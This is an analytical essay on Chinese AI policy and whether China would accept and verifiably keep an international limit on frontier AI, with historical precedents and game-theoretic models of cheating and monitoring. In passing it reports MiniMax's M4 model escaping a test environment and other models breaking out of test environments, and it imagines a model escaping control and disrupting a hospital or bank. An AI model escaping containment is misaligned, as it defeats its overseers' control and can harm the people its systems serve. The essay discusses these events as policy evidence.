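Before publishing a model, DeepSeek tests it without the filters that protect its online service, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without them. This is a sensible precaution, but the tiers depend on what competitors have already released. If another company published a dangerous model, a similar one from DeepSeek could fall into a lower tier without becoming any safer.

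The policy also governs release, so a model that fails the review can remain in use inside the company. Liu only briefly contrasts Chinese and American measures from this period, but the American ones he mentions apply earlier in development, to training. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model to January. DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, the minimum that the 2023 ethics measures require. Its members come from the company's own teams, and it invites outside experts when it considers this necessary.

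### What CnAISDA does

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It began work in February 2025 at an international summit in Paris. Its leading figures include former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying, computer scientist Andrew Yao, and State Council adviser Xue Lan.

The main job of China's AI safety institute is to represent the country in international discussions about AI risk, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). It also advises the government. It cannot impose requirements on developers and, unlike the British and American institutes, does not appear to test frontier models itself. It is a network of existing institutions, with its address at Tsinghua University in Beijing. In October 2025 it still had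 no staff or budget of its own, according to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025).

Three members of CnAISDA, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, have evaluated AI systems, in some cases for catastrophic risks such as advice on making dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues found the quality of this work hard to judge. China therefore has people who could examine a frontier model for the authorities, but CnAISDA gives them no right to enter a laboratory or demand access to an unreleased model.

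A Party decision in 2024 called for an "AI safety supervision system", which many observers took to mean a testing body with duties inside China. Elmgren and colleagues saw CnAISDA as a platform for engagement rather than as that system. Giving CnAISDA staff and access to companies' models would be a much clearer sign of the government's interest in controlling development than another international statement.

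### The missing AI law

China had no general AI law in early November 2026, Caixin reported. The State Council had mentioned drafting one in its work plans in 2023 and 2024. In July 2026, the NDRC's spokesman promised to speed up the process, according to the technology news site IT Home. Another NDRC official addressed the subject at a press conference on 3 November.

Such a law could make a forbidden training run a crime, or require companies to report large runs before they start. It could also let a regulator inspect models that a company uses only internally. But a general law might include none of these powers, because its drafters could keep the exemption for work not offered to the public. A model law by scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, which Zhang and colleagues discuss, would make providers assess an AI model's risks before and during deployment. A national law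 that required only this would still leave a company free to train a frontier model for its own use.

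## Whether China's leaders want limits on frontier AI

If China's leaders wanted to limit frontier AI, they could have the legislature close the gaps in the existing rules. Whether they want limits depends largely on what they would lose and what they expect the United States to do.

### What a limit would cost

Chinese leaders gave up little by banning germline editing and cryptocurrency mining, but they are counting on AI for growth, security and technological independence. In 2017 the government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and in 2025 the State Council set out an "AI Plus" programme to spread AI through scientific research, industry, consumer products, public services and government. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in an essay that the country must treat AI as a strategic industry (translated in Cowhig, *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*,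 2026). Provinces have their own targets, such as Liaoning's goal of an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027 (Singer and Sheehan, *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, 2025).

China could accept a cap on the most capable models and still get much of the economic benefit of these plans from weaker ones. AI Plus depends mostly on companies and local governments using AI, and a province can build its applications on cheap open models without training a frontier model itself.

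The harm to security from limits is harder to avoid. If leaders think the strongest model will decide a cyber or military contest, they may see little use in having the second strongest. In an August 2026 article in Guangming Daily, a Party newspaper, Tsinghua University computer scientist Tang Jie described general AI as the commanding height of future industry and said China still lagged behind the international leaders. He wanted the government to support frontier research. The article's emphasis on catching up matches the government's, though it is one professor's view and not policy.

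### Rules that change with confidence

Singer and Sheehan divide Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four phases. They argue that China's leaders use technology to drive growth when they think the country is behind, and tighten control when they feel strong.

| Phase | How leaders saw China's position in AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
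| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States, or ahead in some areas | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies; rules on algorithms and deep synthesis |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022; youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules on generative AI; general AI law delayed |
| From early 2025 | Near the frontier, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak; investment in AI start-ups down almost 50% in a year | Labelling rules, but also a push to adopt AI |

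The third phase began when Chinese leaders saw from ChatGPT that their companies had fallen behind, just after the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips. The CAC at first carried on as before. Its draft rules of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of all their training data and outputs, which was effectively impossible. Scholars publicly suggested changes, companies such as Baidu lobbied in private, and the final version that July was softer. The NDRC signed it second, ahead of five other bodies. Singer and Sheehan interpret this as a sign that the economic planners had gained influence over AI policy. The legal scholar Zhang Linghan titled an analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security," a phrase common in Party circles.

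Four phases are too few to test the theory well. In the second and third, the economy and confidence in Chinese AI rose and fell together, so either could explain the change in policy. The first phase is more informative because the economy was growing well while leaders thought China was behind. They regulated very little, which suggests China's perceived position in the race matters more than growth. But they may also have regulated little because AI was so new that regulators had hardly begun to write rules for it.

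In the current phase, officials in Zhejiang province have reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors and told recruiters not to approach its staff. Some employees have reportedly handed in their passports because they know things that could count as state secrets. These strict controls are meant to protect DeepSeek as a national asset, not to slow it down. Since 2017, leaders have tightened or loosened their control over content, data and companies, but in every phase they have wanted Chinese AI to advance.

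If the pattern holds, Chinese leaders would be most willing to burden AI companies once they felt secure about China's position. The pacing proposals came from American companies that were still ahead, so a Chinese leader could easily see them as a request to stay behind.

### Official warnings since 2023

Until 2023, "AI safety" in China mostly meant controlling content. That October the government published its Global AI Governance Initiative, a set of principles for developing AI, and a few weeks later it sent representatives to Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. A growing number of senior academics close to the government also began to warn of catastrophic risks, including loss of human control. Progress between governments was slow. When Chinese and American officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the US side brought technical experts to discuss safety, while the Chinese delegation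 was made up more of diplomats with other priorities, and the talks stalled.

Xi's words carry the most authority. In 2025 he told a study session of the Politburo, a group of the Party's most senior leaders, that AI could bring unprecedented risks and challenges. He went further at the 2026 World AI Conference in Shanghai, where he said the international community had to answer four questions together: how people should live with machines once machines begin to think, how to guarantee safety when algorithms take part in decisions, how governance could keep up with the ethical problems, and how everyone could share the benefits.

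The speech puts the subject on the agenda for every official in China, but its questions do not commit Xi to anything, and others can choose which ones to stress. In November 2026 two scholars, one of them from a provincial centre for the study of Xi's political thought, quoted all four questions in Guangming Daily. Their article mentioned the danger of AI getting out of control but was mainly about helping developing countries gain access to the technology.

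The most alarming language appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article warned of an "intelligence explosion" in which AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers understand the term more loosely, as a burst of intelligence. Sheehan considers the article the strongest statement on existential risk in any Chinese outlet of such authority. Officials learn from *Qiushi* which ideas the Party considers acceptable, so the article makes it safer for them to discuss human extinction. But the article may express only the journal's view, and it did not call for slowing AI development.

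Individual scientists have much less authority, though where they publish can matter. In January 2026 People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, printed a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi about why superintelligence had become a worldwide concern. Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, heads a Beijing institute for AI safety and urges caution about superintelligence. He spoke for himself, but the editors evidently thought readers should hear from him.

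These warnings have become more specific since 2023, and they now appear in outlets that the Party controls closely. Chinese leaders have therefore probably heard the argument for limits, and they probably don't regard it as foreign propaganda. But someone who believes that AI could threaten human survival might still want both safeguards and faster development, particularly if a rival is building the same technology.

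### Official replies to the pacing proposals

Chinese officials had an opportunity to say whether they wanted a slowdown when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September 2026 urging the AI industry to slow down. In the essay, he also asked the US government not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad.

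China's commerce ministry called the essay "further proof" that the United States was pursuing technological hegemony, according to Stan's *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (2026). The ministry deals with export controls, so it had reason to concentrate on the chips. The foreign ministry responded in more general terms. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 14 September that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper good governance of AI, and called for open and inclusive development. The next day the foreign ministry added that a few countries or companies alone could not produce an effective solution, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义 学者指中美AI合作需剥离战略竞争* (2026).

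Both ministries speak for the government, so their replies are better evidence of its current position than an article in *Qiushi*. The replies are hostile to Amodei's plan, but neither ministry ruled out every limit. In its second reply, the foreign ministry objected to who was making the decision, so China could still accept an agreement it had helped to write. But a government that wanted to avoid the subject could say the same thing, because a negotiation with many countries might take years.

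Chinese commentators mostly treated pacing as a form of containment. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, said that Amodei was trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing would eventually need China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Ma Jihua, another telecoms analyst, predicted in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." All three spoke to the *Global Times*, a nationalist state newspaper that chooses experts who support its line.

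The containment argument is strong when applied to Amodei's essay. He asked China to trust a slowdown while asking his own government to deny it chips, and a Chinese official could reasonably connect the two. Ma's prediction has held up less well, because on 30 November Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that both companies had slowed some of their work, which Altman said came "at a real competitive cost".

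### "Development is paramount"

Two days later, several of China's leading AI advisers discussed the question at a forum in Hong Kong. "Development is paramount," said Gao Wen, who directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* (2026) quotes the remark from a South China Morning Post report. Gao advises the government but does not decide policy, so his view shows what leaders are hearing from a scientist they trust.

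Gao's position was less absolute than the slogan. He would restrict systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). This exception could become large, because many researchers expect AI to take over more of the work of building its successors, and a model that did so might soon fit Gao's description. A rule based on his exception would apply to development as well as release.

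Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, objected to letting a few company heads set the pace. He preferred to let evidence and the market set it, and to regulate AI like civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety requirements but can still innovate. The comparison supports more regulation than Gong may have intended, since an airline cannot fly a new aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Xue Lan, the State Council adviser who helps lead CnAISDA, was more worried, and warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the boundaries they had set for it.

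Business leaders have a simpler, commercial reason to oppose a slowdown. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, said in September that Chinese laboratories could not yet see the risks that American ones were reporting, and should therefore build faster (Stan, 2026, *‘Speed up their pace’*). Huawei sells AI chips, so it would profit if they did. But if Xu is right that the risks become visible only near the frontier, Chinese developers may take them more seriously as they catch up. MiniMax's disclosure in December that its M4 model could escape from a test environment suggests that this has begun.

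Chinese companies are also pursuing self-improving AI, the kind that worries people most. jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". He has the impression that these companies now expect AI to match humans but have not seriously considered AI far beyond human ability. That would explain why they talk so freely about self-improvement.

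Opinion outside the ministries seems less settled than the official replies. In the Carnegie article *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?*, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang write that Chinese technology and policy circles reacted with scepticism but not rejection, much as people in the United States did.

### The security minister's fear for Party rule

Chen Yixin's September 2026 essay in a CAC magazine could be read as further support for limits. Chen runs the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence agency. He called for faster work on laws covering AI research, development and use, and for a platform to monitor AI's risks and give early warning. Few senior officials have asked so directly for laws that apply before AI systems are released.

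Chen's reasons differed from Amodei's. More than 500 million people in China had used AI products by June, and Chen warned that hostile forces could use AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and on a large scale. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) quotes him calling this "a direct threat to China's political, institutional and ideological security". He also discussed cyberattacks, foreign spies using AI to collect data, and Chinese users giving sensitive information to foreign AI products. An opinion column in The Straits Times, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), notes that he did not mention human extinction.

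A government with these fears would want to monitor users, filter content and keep data at home, which it could do while Chinese companies trained ever stronger models. Chen even wanted more research into chips and software, and he listed foreign restrictions on technology among the dangers. His law on research and development might therefore require companies to protect their data and report to the security services without limiting what they could build.

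China's leaders might still limit AI capability if they feared for Party rule. The Party does not tolerate independent centres of power, and an AI system that its own developers could not control would be one. The leaders might also worry about a private company with exclusive control of a highly capable system, given how they treated Jack Ma. Chen did not make this argument, but it would probably persuade them more easily than an appeal to the welfare of humanity.

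### Three meetings between Trump and Xi

The US government has not offered China a slowdown either. In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would make the United States lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. President Donald Trump compared critics of AI to "very negative forces" and said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way, according to Chen Qingrui's *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (2026). Chinese leaders were therefore responding to proposals from companies whose own government did not support a pause.

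Trump and Xi met three times in 2026 before December. The first came before the September pacing proposals, so the two later meetings are better evidence of how the governments responded to the idea.

The second was a three-day summit in Washington that ended on 26 September. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. Such a channel helps each side explain an accident but does not restrict what either side builds. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

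They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In Xinhua's account, which Guangming Online published as *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. Despite the agreement the White House had announced, Xinhua still used "artificial intelligence" for Xi's remarks and "super intelligence" only for Trump's. Trump asked for more cooperation on super intelligence, farm products and energy. He also warned at the talks that regulation could hold back innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

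The American account was more specific. Trump said the next day that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself (Reuters, in AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xinhua mentioned neither the guardrails nor the military agreement. Xi's phrase about human control could cover both, but so far only the American side has publicly described them as commitments.

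Even the American version would not limit frontier AI, because it covers only one kind of use and a country could comply while training any model it liked. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories should keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

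In Shenzhen Xi sounded more favourable to AI safety than Trump did. He risked little by this, because Trump was unlikely to accept a limit that Xi would then have to observe. A serious American offer of a mutual limit that both sides could check would be a much better test of whether China would accept one. The leaders' next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What has led to restrictions before

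China's earlier restrictions usually followed an event or danger that leaders could not easily ignore. Each of these events or dangers has a possible equivalent in AI. The last column of the table is inferred from how the authorities reacted in the past.

| Trigger | Earlier restriction | Possible equivalent in AI | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scandal or accident | Criminal offence for implanting edited embryos; tighter rules on driver assistance | A Chinese model escapes control and does visible damage | Limits on developing or using similar models |
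| Economic or financial risk | Ban on cryptocurrency mining | Mass unemployment, or heavy losses on data centres | Rules on layoffs or investment |
| Threat to political control | Rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis | AI-run accounts spread dissent | Stricter registration and content checks |

Jobs may be the most immediate of these. Over the past two years, fears that AI will cause lasting unemployment have spread from the public to policy experts and apparently to senior officials, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. The Party also worries that anxious workers could become a political problem. But a government that wanted to protect jobs would have more reason to restrict how employers use AI than how laboratories train it. Economic trouble can also lead the government to loosen AI rules, as it did to help the economy recover when growth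 collapsed and people protested against Covid lockdowns in late 2022.

Financial losses would be even less likely to lead to a limit on frontier AI. For example, the NDRC's curbs on small, underused data centres save money but could leave more resources for the large ones that train frontier models.

China would probably respond fastest to a political threat, because the CAC already has the powers and the staff. But the response would probably resemble the deep synthesis rules and leave development unrestricted.

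Only an accident would give leaders a direct reason to restrict development. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model and it shut down a hospital or a bank, leaders would face questions about who had allowed the experiment and why no law had stopped it, much as they did after He Jiankui's announcement. As with embryo editing, they might forbid only the most alarming work, perhaps on the self-modifying systems that Gao Wen would already restrict, and let other frontier work continue.

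An accident abroad would probably have less effect than one at home. TC260 cited reports of models breaking out of test environments in its September framework, but the framework is voluntary. Leaders might wait for a serious accident at home, and Xue Lan's warning suggests that the company responsible might not anticipate it. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, but an AI accident could affect more people.

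## What could hold China to an international limit, and how others would know

Even if an accident persuaded China's leaders to restrict frontier AI development, foreign governments could infer little from a domestic ban about whether China would keep a treaty. Beijing set the terms of its cryptocurrency mining ban and could have lifted it at any time, just as it loosened its limits on planting GM corn. The mining ban served its purpose at home even though many of the rigs moved to Texas. A treaty on frontier AI would have to hold even when American laboratories might be pulling ahead, each side suspected the other of cheating, or cheating looked advantageous. China's record on its obligations to other countries over ozone-destroying gases, fentanyl and nuclear material is better evidence.

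### CFC-11: a breach that foreign scientists measured

Factories once used CFC-11, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to make insulating foam. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty on such gases, agreed to end its production by 2010. Emissions should then have kept falling as old foam slowly released its remaining gas, but they started to rise in 2013.

Two monitoring stations near China, Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, helped scientists find the source of the rise in CFC-11 emissions. The researchers combined the stations' readings with weather data in computer models that simulate how pollution travels, as they explained in Dialogue Earth. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces. The region emitted about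 7,000 tonnes a year more in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012. That was 40% to 60% of the worldwide increase, or possibly more, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *New atmospheric study pinpoints large-scale CFC-11 emissions in eastern China*. The agency, a campaign group, had found widespread illegal use of the gas among Chinese foam makers in 2018.

The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities had found and closed some illegal production plants. Readings from the same two stations later showed that the region's emissions had fallen to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019. That was about 10,000 (± 3,000) tonnes a year less than in 2014–2017, and no higher than before the rise.

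It is less certain that exposure caused the fall. Emissions of two gases associated with making CFC-11 dropped one to two years before it, which suggests that illegal production declined during 2017 and 2018. Scientists first reported the worldwide rise in May 2018, so some factories may have stopped before anyone abroad complained. The first round of central environmental inspections, completed in 2017, may also have closed some of the plants or scared their owners into stopping.

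The facthory owners broke the rules, and there is no sign that national leaders wanted them to. Foreign measurements therefore helped Beijing deal with local evasion, its usual problem. Leaders also had little reason to protect the trade, because foam makers could use other chemicals and CFC-11 gave China no strategic advantage. A secret AI project backed by the leadership would be a very different breach.

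Detection was also slow. The first public report came five years after emissions began to rise, and scientists needed another year to identify the provinces responsible. The ozone layer could withstand that delay, although products in eastern China may now hold up to 112,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than before 2013, and this will leak out for years.

The monitoring also left some doubt about China's emissions. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimated that the region's emissions of carbon tetrachloride, another ozone-destroying chemical, did about as much damage as the extra CFC-11 had done. Some inventories based on industrial data had assumed that none of the chemical was used in ways that release it into the air. The emissions do not prove a breach, because companies may lawfully use carbon tetrachloride to make other chemicals, but they show why outsiders need their own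 measurements.

### Fentanyl: cooperation that stopped over Taiwan

In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would place all variants of fentanyl, a powerful synthetic opioid, under legal control as a single class, and China did so in May 2019. Until then, chemists had been able to evade the controls by slightly altering the molecule. After the change, direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply, but Chinese suppliers sold the ingredients to Mexican drug gangs, which made the drug themselves. This leakage was much like the movement of mining rigs abroad.

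In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China responded by suspending several kinds of cooperation with the United States, including joint work against drug trafficking. The two governments agreed to resume the drug work when Xi met President Joe Biden in California in November 2023. As part of the deal, the US government lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police forensic institute. In 2024 China placed three more fentanyl ingredients under control.

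The 2019 controls stayed in force throughout the dispute, but American officials lost the cooperation that had helped them trace suppliers and judge how well China was enforcing its rules. If an AI treaty relied on Chinese officials to answer questions and admit inspectors, they could stop doing both in the next crisis over Taiwan. The US government would then have to decide whether China was still complying, with less information than before and more reason for suspicion.

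### Nuclear inspectors at sites China chooses

China lets foreign inspectors into part of its nuclear industry. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require this, because it recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. Under a voluntary agreement in force since 1989, China gives the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) a list of sites, only civilian ones, and the agency chooses which to inspect. It has inspected only a few, including a uranium enrichment plant.

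These inspections show that Chinese authorities can accept foreign inspectors with measuring equipment inside an important plant. They do not show whether China would accept a limit on its own power, because the agreement leaves it free to build nuclear weapons. Inspectors of an AI limit would also need to look for undeclared data centres.

China also voluntarily discloses less than it once did. It used to declare its stock of civilian plutonium to the IAEA every year, but stopped after the declaration for 2016. In 2021, foreign analysts learned of one large expansion of its nuclear forces when they spotted more than 200 new missile silos in commercial satellite images.

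### How long cheating could go unnoticed

A simple repeated game shows why the speed of detection matters. Two countries agree to a limit and decide in each period whether to comply. A country receives *R* per period while both comply and *T* per period while it cheats undetected. Once the other side finds out, the agreement collapses and the cheater receives *P* in every later period, where *T* > *R* > *P*. A discount factor *d*, between zero and one, measures how much the country values the next period compared with this one.

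A country that always complies receives a total of *R*/(1 − *d*). One that cheats for *k* periods before detection receives

*T*(1 − *d*^k)/(1 − *d*) + *P* *d*^k/(1 − *d*)

Compliance is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *d*) and rearranging gives

*d*^k ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

If *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.9, numbers chosen only for illustration, compliance is worth 30 in total. The next table gives the value of cheating.

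| Periods before detection | Value of cheating if *T* = 5 | Value of cheating if *T* = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 17.6 | 27.1 |
| 3 | 20.8 | 34.4 |
| 6 | 28.7 | 52.2 |
| 7 | 30.9 | 57.0 |

With *T* = 5, the agreement holds with a delay of up to six periods, because 0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, just above the 0.5 on the right-hand side of the condition. With *T* = 10, the right-hand side rises to 0.78 and the agreement holds with a delay of only two periods. If each period is a year, the five years that scientists took to notice the CFC-11 emissions would be fast enough with *T* = 5 but far too slow with *T* = 10.

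The model fails if a short lead is decisive. Suppose a country that trains in secret for two years gains a military or economic advantage that nobody can reverse. When others found out, it would permanently receive something better than *R* instead of falling back to *P*. Any detection that took two years or more would come too late, however much the country valued the future. Leaders who believed that AI works this way, or believed that their rivals thought so, would have a reason to cheat first, even without proof.

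### An agreement that gets harder to keep

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which the leading country is only six months ahead. In the main example, the country that is behind gets 81% of its early progress from ideas that spread from the leader. This source runs out as the gap closes, so a secret project would need 12 months to reach the level at which the leader had stopped. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, which shortens the time available to respond. A secret project would catch up in 8.6 months if it began a year into the pause, and in 5.7 months if it began after two years.

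Gan gives each country 2.5 points if both comply and 1 if the agreement collapses into an open race. A country that breaks out successfully gets 3.2. Breaking out therefore stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%. At the start of the pause, inspectors could reach that chance even if they took 31 months on average to find a secret project. As the time to catch up shrinks, they have to search harder to keep the same chance, which costs more.

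In Gan's model, neither country will accept monitoring if the burden exceeds the 1.5 points it gains from the agreement. At the burden Gan assumes, monitoring stops being worthwhile 18.9 months into the pause, when a cheater could catch up in less than 6.9 months. Halving the burden moves that point to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement impossible from the first day. Some of the model's inputs come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose own plan for the United States and China includes a five-year pause.

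These dates depend on assumed payoffs, so they are not forecasts. A government relying on deterrence would also feel it was harder to achieve than the 32% figure suggests, because a cheater would still have a 68% chance of success. A leader who feared that one breakout could decide the contest would want much better odds. In Gan's example, a breakout would not decide the contest, because the country that had been ahead would restart on schedule and still be first to build AI that outperformed top human experts. The cheater would need some other reason to break out, such as the chance to launch a cyberattack during its temporary lead.

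Monitoring also carries a security risk that the model leaves out. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can endanger a country's security. An inspector who can confirm that a Chinese data centre is not training a forbidden AI model may also learn where to attack the centre, or how its owner trains permitted models.

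### Chips, buildings, electricity and ideas

Outsiders could observe some parts of AI development much better than others. Algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get the same result with less compute, would be the hardest of the four parts in the table to check.

| | What others could learn without China's help | What inspections could add | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Foreign sales, customs records, suppliers' accounts | A count of chips on site; cameras to show whether anyone moves them | Smuggled chips and unreported domestic production |
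| Data centres | Satellite and infrared images; purchases of specialised parts | Checks for hidden rooms | Small, underground or underwater sites |
| Power use | Analysis of grids and power stations | Detailed readings that may show whether chips are training a model | Private generators and more efficient chips |
| Algorithmic progress | Published papers and tests of released models | Interviews with staff and access to training records | Methods that a laboratory keeps secret |

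Large AI data centres are easier to detect because they use so much power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts, and that only about 500 data centres in the world have a capacity above 10 megawatts. Intelligence agencies could monitor that many sites. But a determined state could generate the power off the grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

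Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. At that rate, the same amount of computing would need about 32 megawatts after three years and 12 after five, so hundreds of ordinary sites would eventually be at least as large as a forbidden one. Better algorithms would reduce the power needed further. A treaty that capped compute would have to lower the cap regularly, and each side would have to reveal enough about its methods for the other to agree on how far to lower it.

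Inspectors would also need to know what a declared data centre was doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says that total electricity use would reveal little, but that more detailed readings of how it varies might distinguish training from serving customers. It also suggests checking a data centre's design for places to hide equipment, as the IAEA does with nuclear facilities. The paper combines several methods because each can fail, and says that with most of them inspectors would struggle to find a hidden site with tight security.

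Chips outside China further complicate verification. *Bessent on AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a data centre in Malaysia that may serve Tencent. Satellite images can show such a building but not who rents it. But foreign inspectors might get into it more easily than a site in China, because the host government could demand access and customer records.

China's open models are currently the one good source outsiders have on its algorithmic progress, because foreign researchers can test them for an unexpected jump in ability. That source would disappear if China restricted publication, as its proposed export controls on leading models might do. Foreign governments would then depend heavily on people such as spies, whistleblowers and researchers who agreed to interviews.

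The CFC-11 and fentanyl cases both suggest that each side should have a way to check compliance that the other cannot block. Beijing could suspend talks with American drug officials, but it could not stop the wind from carrying CFC-11 to the Gosan monitoring station in South Korea. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would similarly have the United States and China verify each other's compliance independently, in addition to leading a small governing council. However, no equivalent of the Gosan station exists for detecting algorithms, and satellites cannot distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one.

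### Goldstein and Salib's proposal to use trade

Observation can deter cheating only if cheaters face consequences, and it doesn't give China a reason to join an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will reject any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the US government to threaten to throttle trade with China, and to be ready to do so if necessary, to obtain a deal that binds both countries.

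In the repeated game, a lasting trade penalty would lower *P*, the cheater's payoff after the agreement collapses. With *T* = 10, lowering *P* from 1 to −1 would raise the tolerable delay in detection from two periods to four. Besides making it costlier for China to refuse a deal, trade pressure could compensate for slow detection. It would not help if a short lead were decisive, because a country that expected to win outright would accept some lost exports.

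The threat would also have to be credible, and Chinese leaders have recent reasons to doubt it. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs of 145% on Chinese goods and then reduced them, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). China had meanwhile restricted exports of rare earths, metals that American factories need for magnets in cars and weapons. That autumn, stalled trade talks halted American soybean exports to China, and farmers lost billions of dollars in sales to South American suppliers, according to Reuters reporting quoted in ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) concludes that fear of trade disruption was already changing American strategy and giving Beijing leverage.

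The US government would also need allies. US chip controls already require Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands to accept lost sales in China, as Axios points out. These allies would have to sacrifice more to support broader trade pressure, and Trump's tariffs have given them reasons to reconsider cooperating.

Fentanyl is a mildly encouraging precedent for Goldstein and Salib. Trump put a 20% tariff on Chinese goods over the drug in early 2025 and halved it that November, after China agreed to restrict exports of more ingredients to North America. Pressure can therefore produce a concession, but those ingredients were worth little to China compared with frontier AI. A foreign government can also judge whether an export rule on chemicals is working partly from what its own police seize.

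A trade threat might also get China to sign without changing what its leaders want. They would still object to being second, and they would have a new reason to make China less dependent on American customers. Once they had done so, China would lose less by leaving the agreement. Many Chinese commentators already regard pacing as containment, and a trade ultimatum would seem to confirm their view.

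The US government could instead offer China something valuable, most obviously advanced chips. The Carnegie Endowment argued in May 2026 that the US government should reject any deal to relax chip controls in return for Chinese safety measures, and that a grand bargain on AI was neither realistic nor desirable. Gan's model suggests that offering chips would also make an agreement harder to enforce. If the country that was behind had as much compute as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

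Carnegie still favoured talks on the most extreme risks, because China had begun to invest more in AI safety. Talks could also build on similarities in policy. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, compared 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and found at least moderate agreement on every major category of risk except privacy. They collected the documents in April 2024, before the more recent Chinese warnings.

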